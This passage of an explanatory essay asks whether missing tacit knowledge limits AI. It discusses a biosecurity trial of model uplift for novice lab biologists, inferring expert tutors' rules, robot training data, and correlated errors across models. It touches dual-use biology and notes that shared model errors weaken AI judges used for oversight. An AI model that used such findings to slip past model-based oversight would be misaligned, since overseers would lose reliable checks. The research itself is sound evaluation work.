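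### Does tacit knowledge explain the result?

The participants' own ratings suggest that it does. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may convey better than text how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because participants who liked them could split their votes among several. Still, participants with access to models rated them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have been useful.

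The results for individual tasks suggest the opposite. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells without a mentor or a language model. Before the trial, this looked like the task that would depend most on tacit knowledge, since people usually learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor. Far fewer people than expected managed to assemble DNA, even though that task begins with a puzzle they could solve entirely at a computer.

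Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, with colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose a suitable joining method and the right pieces from a list of 17. In the original analysis, 60 people with access to models requested materials. Of these, 56 requested the right ones but only 12 finished the task, so 44 people appeared to have chosen correctly and then failed at the lab work.

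However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. Their counts cover all 77 people in the group.

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
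| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 31 followed a plan that could not have worked however skilled they were, and only 17 had a workable plan. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% under the original count. The 41% is probably too high an estimate for the whole group, because people who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful at the bench.

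Much of the trouble with the unworkable plans came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found wrong advice from the models throughout the transcripts, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. That should help beginners with the puzzle, though only another trial could show how many more would finish the task.

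Choosing the pieces takes careful comparison of DNA sequences, which a participant could give to the model as text. A mistake there comes from faulty reasoning or from the participant supplying too little information, and doesn't show that anything was missing from the training corpus. Missing know-how could well explain many of the failures among the 17 people who had a workable plan, and perhaps some of the other 31 would have failed at the bench too.

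Debate about the trial tends to merge the question of why so few people in either group finished with the question of why models helped so little beyond the internet. Tacit knowledge may explain why so few finished. But the trial's main comparison was between having models and having only the internet, and for assembling DNA, wrong advice is a better-documented reason that models added so little.

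### What a written test can measure

Models had looked much more capable on written tests. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Trial participants had access to o3.

Models also help beginners with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with models did better than beginners with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts.

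A high score on a written test might not carry over to the bench, even if the test includes troubleshooting questions. People treat these questions as tests of tacit knowledge because they may draw on experience that is hard to find in textbooks. But a question with a written answer can cover only what somebody has put into words, so it tests relational knowledge at most. A model could answer every such question correctly and still be unable to tell a beginner how a steady hand feels.

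The wording of a question can also supply part of the answer. An expert who writes "the cells have stopped dividing and the liquid is cloudy" has already noticed what matters. A beginner may not notice the cloudiness, or may not think it worth mentioning. Sending the model a photograph could get around this, but 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded an image. Those who uploaded more images were no more successful at growing cells, though, so it isn't clear that more pictures would have helped. LabBench and BioBasicsBench, the tests built from real laboratory records and images, avoid some of the tidy wording but still don't involve a person doing the lab work.

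The METR essay adds that a trial like this measures users' skill as well as the model's ability, so people who were better at questioning the models might have got more out of them. The trial could therefore understate how much the same models could help practised users, while the written tests overstate how much they help beginners. Using the models more was not enough by itself, since heavier users did no better at growing cells.

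### Two arguments that tacit knowledge limits AI

Collins recently applied the idea of collective knowledge to language models in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. The paper starts from the claim that human intelligence resides in groups, just as English belongs to a society and not to any one speaker. People acquire a group's knowledge by taking part in its conversations and activities. Language models imitate members of these groups remarkably well because they learn from what the groups have written. But researchers at the frontier of a science are still deciding what counts as data and finding words for it, and a model that takes no part in this can't contribute to it.

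*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) supports this with a 2014 study of how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper in their field. The physicists relied mostly on tacit knowledge built up by talking in closed groups of experts, which models "cannot or do not currently" access.

The Active Site trial does little to test this argument, because the participants were learning established techniques. Collins accepts that AI can solve problems with fixed rules and clean data, including in molecular biology, where scientists largely agree on the basic entities. The DNA puzzle is that sort of problem, so Collins would expect the improvement in 2026.

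LabBench is more relevant because it tested the choice of the next experiment. One-sentence hints corrected the agents' decisions, so at least some of the missing judgement could be put into words, although someone who already had that judgement had to write the hints.

The phrase "cannot or do not currently" also covers two different claims. If models only lack access to experts' conversations, developers could ask for recordings, and the gap would be like the one in oral knowledge. If a model has to take part in the community to understand its judgements, recordings won't be enough. Researchers could test this by giving a model transcripts of a specialist group's meetings and asking it to predict which new papers the group will dismiss. If the transcripts didn't improve its predictions, that would support Collins's view.

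The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a broader claim in the book *Turing's Mistake*. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning says machine learning can't capture five areas of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday interaction, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. A computer can only work on what someone has encoded as data or instructions. A violinist can play beautifully without being able to tell a pupil how. Nobody knows how to encode that skill, so Denning concludes that machines can't acquire it. As evidence, Denning cites Cyc, a project that collected 25 million common-sense facts over 40 years without producing an expert system that matched experts.

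The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can describe it" to "no machine can learn it". Cyc shows that writing out common sense by hand doesn't work very well, but language models learn from examples and don't need anyone to state the rules. Most native speakers can't explain their language's grammar, yet models learned to use it. The SimpleBench scores suggest that common sense, the first area on Denning's list, is also easier for models to learn than the argument implies.

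Denning even expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own that people can't understand. If so, a machine could perform a skill well without anyone encoding the tacit knowledge people use. No test of performance can settle the remaining claim, that a machine can't know how the music feels to the violinist.

Denning's argument is better supported for performance skills, at least for now. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) also finds that AI puts less direct pressure on craftspeople's bodily skills than on work done at a computer. The difference between the on-screen tasks and the Active Site trial fits that pattern. Whether the pattern lasts will depend largely on data about movement and touch, which robots can supply.

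### Inferring tutors' rules from what they do

If experts can't explain what they do, a model might be able to work it out from examples. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths tutoring. GPT-4o received 320 short conversations, each ending with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. It then had to write down how the experts decide what to say.

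For comparison, the team used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. They also had GPT-4o write rules without seeing any conversations, to find out how much it already knew about tutoring.

The first test checked whether each set of rules helped GPT-4o write good replies in 122 new conversations. In the second, 456 people who had no experience tutoring maths read one of the guides or none, then wrote replies themselves. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first test also for how human they sounded.

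| Guidance | Gain in GPT-4o's replies | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' own guide | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's rules, no conversations seen | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's rules from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |

(A negative gap means that the novices scored slightly higher than the experts.)

The third row matters most for judging what the model recovered. Without seeing any expert replies, GPT-4o wrote rules about as good as the ones the experts had given in interviews, so only the improvement from 0.43 to 0.72 can have come from watching the experts.

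That improvement may not be very deep. The rules from the conversations beat the experts' guide mainly on caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either test. One of the new rules was to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. The experts' guide mentioned encouragement, but as one of ten options, so a novice could easily miss it. The experts had therefore put at least some of this knowledge into words, and the model may just have made it more prominent.

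Cho and colleagues checked their result in several ways, including by varying the number of example conversations. With only one to three, the rules were poor and unstable. They improved with more examples, then levelled off. The team takes this as a sign that the model learned how experts decide and didn't just copy their style, though copying style could also improve with more examples.

They also replaced the rules with general advice on correcting students, taken from two university teaching websites. This advice did about as well overall, but the rules from the conversations produced more useful replies, which suggests that they contained something specific to maths. In a version of the experiment where GPT-4o could search a larger set of 420 conversations, its rules also beat the general advice overall.

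To check GPT-4o's scoring of the replies, the team asked eight experienced tutors to rate a sample of 40. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The main results held when the team repeated the first test with two newer Claude models. With the older Claude 3 Haiku, the inferred rules were no better than no rules.

These checks don't explain why, in the first test, the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies without any guidance. Either GPT-4o was already nearly as good as expert teachers, or the scoring missed part of what makes them expert. The experiment can't show which is true because it didn't measure whether a child learned more from one reply than from another.

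Tutoring by text is also an easy case, since everything the expert does is already in writing. Digital Green had a similar opportunity in Bihar, where it trained a model on experts' corrections to farming advice. The same approach could work for a doctor's referral letters or an editor's changes, but a potter's decisions go unrecorded unless somebody films them.

### Filming craftspeople at work

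In *(De)composing Craft* (2025), Batra, Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 experienced craftspeople, including woodworkers, metalworkers, knitters and a baker, about how they record their methods. Twelve took photographs, seven used notes or sketches and four made videos.

Video showed movements that were hard to put into words, but it missed a lot. A machinist pointed out that neither a photograph nor a video shows how much force to use when bending metal. A knitter said that fingers get in the way of the camera. The baker said filming made baking two to three times slower because they had to keep washing their hands and checking the camera.

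The craftspeople disagreed about how much a learner can get from video alone. One sculptor could not learn to knit from YouTube and went to a workshop, where somebody occasionally came by to point out small mistakes, but the manager of a knitting studio had learned from YouTube. A video can't correct a learner's mistakes, which may matter more to some learners than to others. A language model with a camera feed of the learner could in principle give such corrections, if it could recognise the mistakes.

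From the interviews, the team developed a scheme for recording what ordinary instructions leave out. Its seven elements include adjustments to the material, departures from the usual pattern, and mistakes that the maker undid. The team also built software based on this scheme. An expert films a piece of work while talking through it, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro turns the video into a diagram of steps and decisions. The expert then corrects and annotates the diagram.

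Seven expert crocheters tried the software with videos of 15 to 20 minutes. Seeing the diagram helped some of them notice what they had left out. One realised that the video never included the number of rows to make, a simple example of relational knowledge. The experts could also choose how much detail to show, so that a beginner would see how to form a loop and an experienced crocheter could skip it.

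The team checked the diagrams through questionnaires and interviews. Most participants also spent about ten minutes studying the previous person's diagram and explaining what that person had done. These checks show whether another expert finds a diagram understandable, but not whether anyone could use it to make the object. All seven participants had at least five years' experience, so they could fill in much of what was missing. A stricter test would give the diagram to one group of less experienced crocheters and the plain video to another, and have independent judges compare the results.

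The software also depends on the experts to describe what they are doing. If the machinist adds a note to press fairly hard at one point and less hard at another, a reader learns that the force has to change, but not how much force to use. Measuring the force would take a sensor in the tool or on the hand.

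## Physical skill: teaching robots to handle objects

People can fill in the forces missing from written instructions because they have handled objects all their lives. A robot has no such experience, so its developers have to identify what instructions and videos leave out and then collect that information.

### What a description of a movement leaves out

The instructions for putting a plug into a wall socket are short: line up the pins with the holes and push until the plug is flush with the wall. Most adults can do this even when the socket is hidden behind a sofa.

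People can fit a plug into a socket by touch. They rest the pins lightly on the socket and slide the plug around until the pins catch in the holes. Pressing hard here would make the search more difficult, because friction would hold the plug in place. Once the pins have caught, people push much harder. If the plug then sticks, they can usually feel whether it is crooked and needs a wiggle, or the metal contacts inside are just tight and need more force.

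The instructions leave out how hard to push at each stage, when to switch from searching to pushing, and how to correct a mistake by feel. Collins would call this somatic knowledge. Adding a force in newtons would not help much, because the right force varies by socket and people adjust it continuously.

Training data made from video usually leave out force too. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, describe each hand at each moment with three numbers for its position, four for its orientation and one, g, for how far it is open. They calculate g from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

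g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed),

where d_closed and d_open are the distances for a closed and an open hand. A hand that holds a plate gently and one that grips it hard have almost the same d, so the data barely distinguish them.

Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy works for Objectways, an Indian company that sells recordings of manual work. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), he explains that many people in India eat from steel plates, which a robot can grip hard or even drop without damaging them. The same grip would smash the ceramic plates many Americans use, so Objectways also pays Americans to film their own housework. Their videos may show slower, more careful movements, but they don't show how hard anyone is gripping.

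### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large model. By contrast, the largest dataset from robots under human control covered about one year. Collecting it took developers almost a year, so at that rate they would need 100,000 years to match the text and images.

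The estimate for text is easy to check. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 131 million words a year and 13 trillion in 100,000 years, about the size of a frontier model's corpus.

The estimate for robots depends on which data are counted. Ma and colleagues used 14,618 hours of robot data, or 1.7 years, and up to 50,000 hours of first-person video of people, or 5.7 years. They also mention a model called Dyna-2, whose developers used a million hours of such video, or 114 years. Counting that video would shrink the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 900. But video of people contains no robot movements, so Goldberg would not count it in full.

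Years are also a poor unit for comparing the two kinds of data. A robot's camera may take ten pictures a second, nearly all of them almost identical to the one before, whereas a page of text repeats itself much less. The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* therefore counts each picture as only one useful token. On that basis, a single robot working without a break would need about 6,300 years to produce two trillion tokens, the size of the corpus for the language model Llama 2. The post raises this to 70,000 years to allow for idle time and then divides it:

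70,000 / (1,000 robots × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years.

The two factors of ten are assumed savings from simulation and from video of people. According to the post, these savings might not multiply. If the hardest part is the physics of contact between a gripper and an object, neither source may help much, in which case the same 1,000 robots would need 70 years.

The comparison also assumes that robots need as much data as language models. They may need less, because many robot models start from a model that has already learned language and vision. Goldberg expects them to need more, because physical skill is more complex. The ratio can't show how much data robots need, so it is more useful to measure how much they improve as developers add data.

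### Ways to collect the data

The most direct method is to have a person steer the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. The recorded movements suit the robot's own body, which is a big advantage. But eight hours of this work yield only eight hours of data, as Goldberg points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). The recordings also tend to come from few places. When Ma and colleagues increased their robot data from 8,475 to 14,618 hours, success in unfamiliar simulated scenes stayed at about 71%.

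Simulation is much cheaper. A program can generate as many attempts as a developer's computing budget allows, along with the exact motor commands. According to Goldberg, simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Friction depends on microscopic features of a surface, and materials bend slightly under pressure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a widely used set of robot tests, therefore combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones.

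First-person video, from a camera on a worker's head, is easier to collect in large amounts because no robot has to be there. It also covers far more places and kinds of work. *IronMind* (2026) lists the weaknesses of this video: human hands have different joints from robot hands, finger-tracking software makes mistakes, and the accompanying text often matches the movements only loosely. Some Objectways workers avoid the difference in hands by holding robot-style claws while they film themselves. They screw and unscrew lids about 100 times on bottles of many shapes.

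A model can learn the colour of a banana from pictures alone, but it learns much less about movement that way. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 hours of video only to predict what happens next. After further training on robot demonstrations, it succeeded about 13% of the time when the background changed. A model that also learned to predict the hand movements in half of the same video reached 40%.

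Robots can also learn from their own attempts while doing paid work. These data include contact with real objects and failures, which are as useful here as in laboratory notebooks. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million parcels. Such data lack variety, because a sorting machine only sorts parcels. A robot must also be good enough for someone to buy before it can collect any data. Goldberg, who has a commercial interest in this method, recommends starting with it and using conventional engineering to make the first robots reliable.

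### Whether the skill carries over

More video helps robots learn from demonstrations. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models at NVIDIA on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video. They then gave each model the same robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as separating one playing card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 with the least video to 0.71 with the most. The score gives partial credit, so it is not a success rate. A robot that picked up a pair of tongs but never the fruit still scored 0.4.

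The team also tested how well the models predicted human hand movements in new videos, and fitted the error L to

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D.

D is presumably in thousands of hours of video, so the error fell from 0.024 to about 0.015. The paper defines D as hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible.

In a second NVIDIA experiment, a robot was tested on new tasks after a single robot demonstration and 100 matching human ones. It folded a shirt successfully 88% of the time and unscrewed bottle caps 55% of the time. This worked only if the model had first learned from both the large video collection and a small set of recordings in which people and robots did similar tasks, with about 50 hours of people and four hours of robots. These are NVIDIA's own results, and the main tests had roughly ten to twenty attempts per task.

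Ma and colleagues, from several universities and NVIDIA, tested whether a robot's skill carries over to new surroundings. The table gives success rates in simulation after 50 demonstrations of each task in a plain scene. Each figure covers 2,500 attempts across 50 tasks.

| First-person video | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
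| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In the original plain scene, success stayed between 87% and 89% however much video the model had seen, so the video mainly helped the robot cope with changes to the scene. From 100 hours up, each tenfold increase in video raised success in changed scenes by eight or nine percentage points, so the next gain of that size would take 500,000 hours.

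The models with more video also processed more examples in training, which could explain part of the gain. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the number of training steps constant and still found an improvement with every increase in video, from zero to 7,831 hours. The developers tested their own model on four real tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

The variety of tasks matters as well as the hours of video. Ma and colleagues compared two series of video collections, one that covered 2,288 tasks at every size and one that started with only 62. The second series improved faster, which they emphasise, because it started from a lower level and both series ended with the same 5,000 hours. At 100 hours, the fitted lines imply an advantage of about eight points for the more varied series when the background changed. A developer who can collect only 100 hours would therefore do better to film many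 tasks briefly.

Transferring skills to tasks without demonstrations is much harder. On 20 such tasks with a real robot, adding 45,938 hours of human video to the 14,618 hours of robot data raised the average success rate from 20.0% to 30.5%.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower success rates from a much larger test. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, evaluators tried five specialised robot models and three general models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They made up tasks with whatever objects were there and compared two systems at a time without knowing which they were. In 5,699 comparisons, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. The success rate was 30.7% on the tasks evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

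The team then trained the five specialised models on 20 other tasks, using 100 demonstrations of each, recorded with the same robot in the same place as the test. The table shows the best model's average over five tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

| Robot | Best model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 94% |
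| Unitree G1, a humanoid | None | 0% |

A video of a robot working smoothly may therefore show only that it has practised that task in that room. The two parts of the test used different tasks, so the gap between 13% and 94% doesn't measure the effect of the demonstrations precisely.

Models trained on the same demonstrations often failed at different tasks. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but placed the marker in 88% of attempts. These models differ in design and earlier training, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that shared data lead to shared errors.

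Some failures came at the end of a task. π0.5 got a laptop nearly closed in all 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 17, and MolmoAct2 got it nearly closed in 24 but fully closed it in seven. This may be because the lid needs a firmer push at the end, and recordings of position don't capture force well.

Roboticists disagree about how quickly robots will get better at handling objects. Goldberg said in 2025 that humanoid robots would not be working as surgeons or butlers within ten years. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine gives 2030 as a median estimate for when robots will run households on their own. Levine, who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, expects working robots to collect the data that improve them. The robots tested in late 2026 were far from able to run a household, but a single round of tests can't show how fast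 robots are improving.

### Pay and consent for the people filmed

Developers want millions of hours of first-person video, and much of it comes from workers with little bargaining power. NPR visited a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons. Kirubakaran had worn a camera three times without being told why, and learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings would train robots to do the same job. The job pays $90 a month, or less than 40 cents an hour, for working from about nine to six, six days a week.

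Some other workers sign up because they are paid by the hour to record. NPR reports that many others, like Kirubakaran, appear to have no choice about wearing the camera. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, calls this "exploitation of labor". Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, replies that robots will cost more than Indian workers, and that clients in India want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees. Even if he is right, the workers may not have agreed to be filmed.

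Chinese companies are also recruiting large numbers of people to record their movements, as Zhou (2026) reports in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*. Other people may end up in the data without taking part in a recording project. About 80% of the video that Ma and colleagues used came from the internet, and the people who posted it may never have expected robots to learn from it.

*In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical work. The company says its customers include three frontier AI labs, so some of this footage may reach language models.

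### Bad at doing, but not necessarily at advising

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that language models can solve olympiad mathematics problems but can't write the answer with a pencil. This is a limit on their physical skill, and it doesn't show that they would give bad advice about holding a pencil.

A model can identify the right object and still fail at the physical task. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control two simulated robot arms without any special training. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, a higher rate than any of 40 specialised models, although it also received written task descriptions that they did not. On tasks that needed precision, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with about 20% for one specialised model. In a task based on the game of mahjong, it chose the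 right tile in at least one of 50 attempts but never completed the task, while one specialised model completed it 90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after GPT-6 Astra damaged equipment. The model seemed to them to understand the tasks better than it carried them out. But they can't tell how many of its failures came from missing physical knowledge rather than from misjudging distances in the camera images or from the way it had to issue commands.

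They also tested whether an example would help. On 340 matched attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.9% of the time without one, 17.9% with pictures and hand positions from a successful attempt, and 12.9% with a written description of that attempt. The drop with the written description is too large to be chance. The example came from a different arrangement of the same objects, so the model may have copied positions that no longer applied, which a person would probably have ignored.

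None of these results measures how good a model's written advice is. A model that could never fit a plug itself could still give good instructions for fitting one, because the person asking needs the right steps and a warning about damaged cables, and can do the rest by feel.

People have to act on advice to test it, as the beginners did in the Active Site trial. The best-documented bad advice in that trial was about choosing DNA, which does not involve touch.

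A model's lack of physical knowledge is more likely to make its advice fail when the reader lacks that knowledge too. Plumbers write that a plastic fitting should be "hand-tight", and other plumbers know what that means. Several models may repeat the phrase to a beginner, who cracks the fitting or leaves it leaking. Giving the same instructions to beginners and checking their pipes for leaks would reveal the problem, but comparing the models' answers would not.

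## Whether the gaps explain the errors that models share

A beginner who gets the same bad plumbing advice from three models will probably trust it. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes on tests, but nobody has done this for practical advice. The mistakes that models share on tests could come from gaps in the training data or from several other causes.

### How often models err together

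*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

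Random picking is a low baseline, because question writers often include one wrong option that looks right. If 70% of all wrong answers go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two models that err independently will still agree on 53.5% of the questions they both get wrong. Much of the 60% could therefore come from how people wrote the questions.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company added only about two percentage points to a pair's agreement, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added more than five. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Their measure is

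κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often two models give the same answer and c_exp is how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracy. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. It also assumes that chance errors spread evenly over the wrong options, so tempting options raise it too.

In a more recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with a reference answer. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and two judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open models had a correlation of only 0.20.

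In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an even higher figure, but it is misleading. Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster.

Spiro defines the error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters give unrelated random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will have a correlation of

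0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86,

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 is the variance of each forecaster's guesses. Two forecasters who know nothing and share nothing would thus score higher than the three models did. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this problem.

### From correlation to false agreement

Users who compare two models need to know how often both will accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for this false agreement:

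FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the error correlation. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, the formula gives the following results.

| Error correlation | Independent part | Extra part | False agreement |
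|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

Even a moderate correlation makes false agreement three or four times as common as it would be with independent errors. But the rate of false agreement also depends on the models' accuracy. If both models accepted only 5% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 would give false agreement of 2.0%, less than the 3.3% for the less correlated pair in the table.

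The two non-zero correlations are averages from the study itself. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. For these figures, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge whether a claim was true from a model's internal state rather than its written answers. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

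But pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Two of the families contained only one model each, and these were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without those two families, false agreement fell by only about one percentage point with the first probe and did not change with the second. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing a second model based only on its developer is a poor strategy.

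### Wrong answer keys can look like shared errors

If an answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. The effect is strongest for accurate models, because a smaller share of their apparent mistakes are real.

Suppose 5% of the reference answers used by Hossain and colleagues were wrong, and each judge independently made real mistakes on 3.5% of the pairs. Each judge would then appear 92% accurate. Their error correlation would be 0.55, and two judges would appear to err together about seven times as often as chance predicts. These figures are almost the same as the published ones, even though the judges' real mistakes in this example are independent.

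The example doesn't prove that the reference answers are wrong, but the study's checks don't rule it out. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference answers at random, and the correlation between the small open models hardly changed. But these models are right less than two thirds of the time, so reversed answers affect their correlation much less than they would affect the frontier judges'. The team also adjusted the frontier judges' correlation for how many small models failed on each pair, and it stayed the same. Small models would often miss a wrong reference answer, so this adjustment can't remove the effect of wrong answers either. Experts could settle the matter by rechecking the pairs (at most about 30) that all three judges got wrong.

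Wrong answer keys could also partly explain why better models agree more on their errors. If 5% of the keys in a four-option test were wrong and all real errors were random, two models that know 60% of the answers would agree on 37% of the questions marked wrong for both, and two that know 90% would agree on 78%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) documents faulty questions and keys in MMLU, the question set behind the first leaderboard. Goel and colleagues found that difficulty explains little of the trend, but that doesn't rule out wrong keys, because a question with a wrong key need not be difficult.

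In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered 1,500 questions about images. For 8.9% of the questions, every usable answer was the same and differed from the answer key. People rechecking the test had found a close error rate. The errors they found may not be in the same questions, but unanimous disagreement with the key is a good reason to check the key first.

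### Errors that need no missing facts

Models also share errors on questions that contain all the information needed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' error correlation averaged 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges provide only as much information as

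9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. In about half of these errors, the models saw a contradiction where most people didn't.

Kohli tested whether difficulty explains this. By majority vote, independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%, but the real panel reached 72%. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each pair, explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. This doesn't fully rule out difficulty, because pairs that people find easy may still be hard for models. But a missing fact is an unlikely cause. The models seem to share a broader definition of contradiction than people use.

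*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined such errors one by one. Four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The study counts four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one of these, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. In another, they named the right product but left out details of its three-dimensional structure. These two errors come from shared conventions about how to answer.

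Colombian law is closer to the local knowledge discussed in earlier sections. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. On 27 of the questions (9%), at most three models were right, which is no better than guessing.

Manrique and colleagues examined what made the ten hardest questions hard. Two referred to a document that the models did not receive, two had "both" or "none" as the right option, and one had an error in its text. Others were ambiguous or about disputed doctrine. Only one clearly required a fact the models could not have learned, a recent court ruling, though a second may have too. Faulty questions tend to be among the hardest, so missing facts could be a more common cause of errors on the rest.

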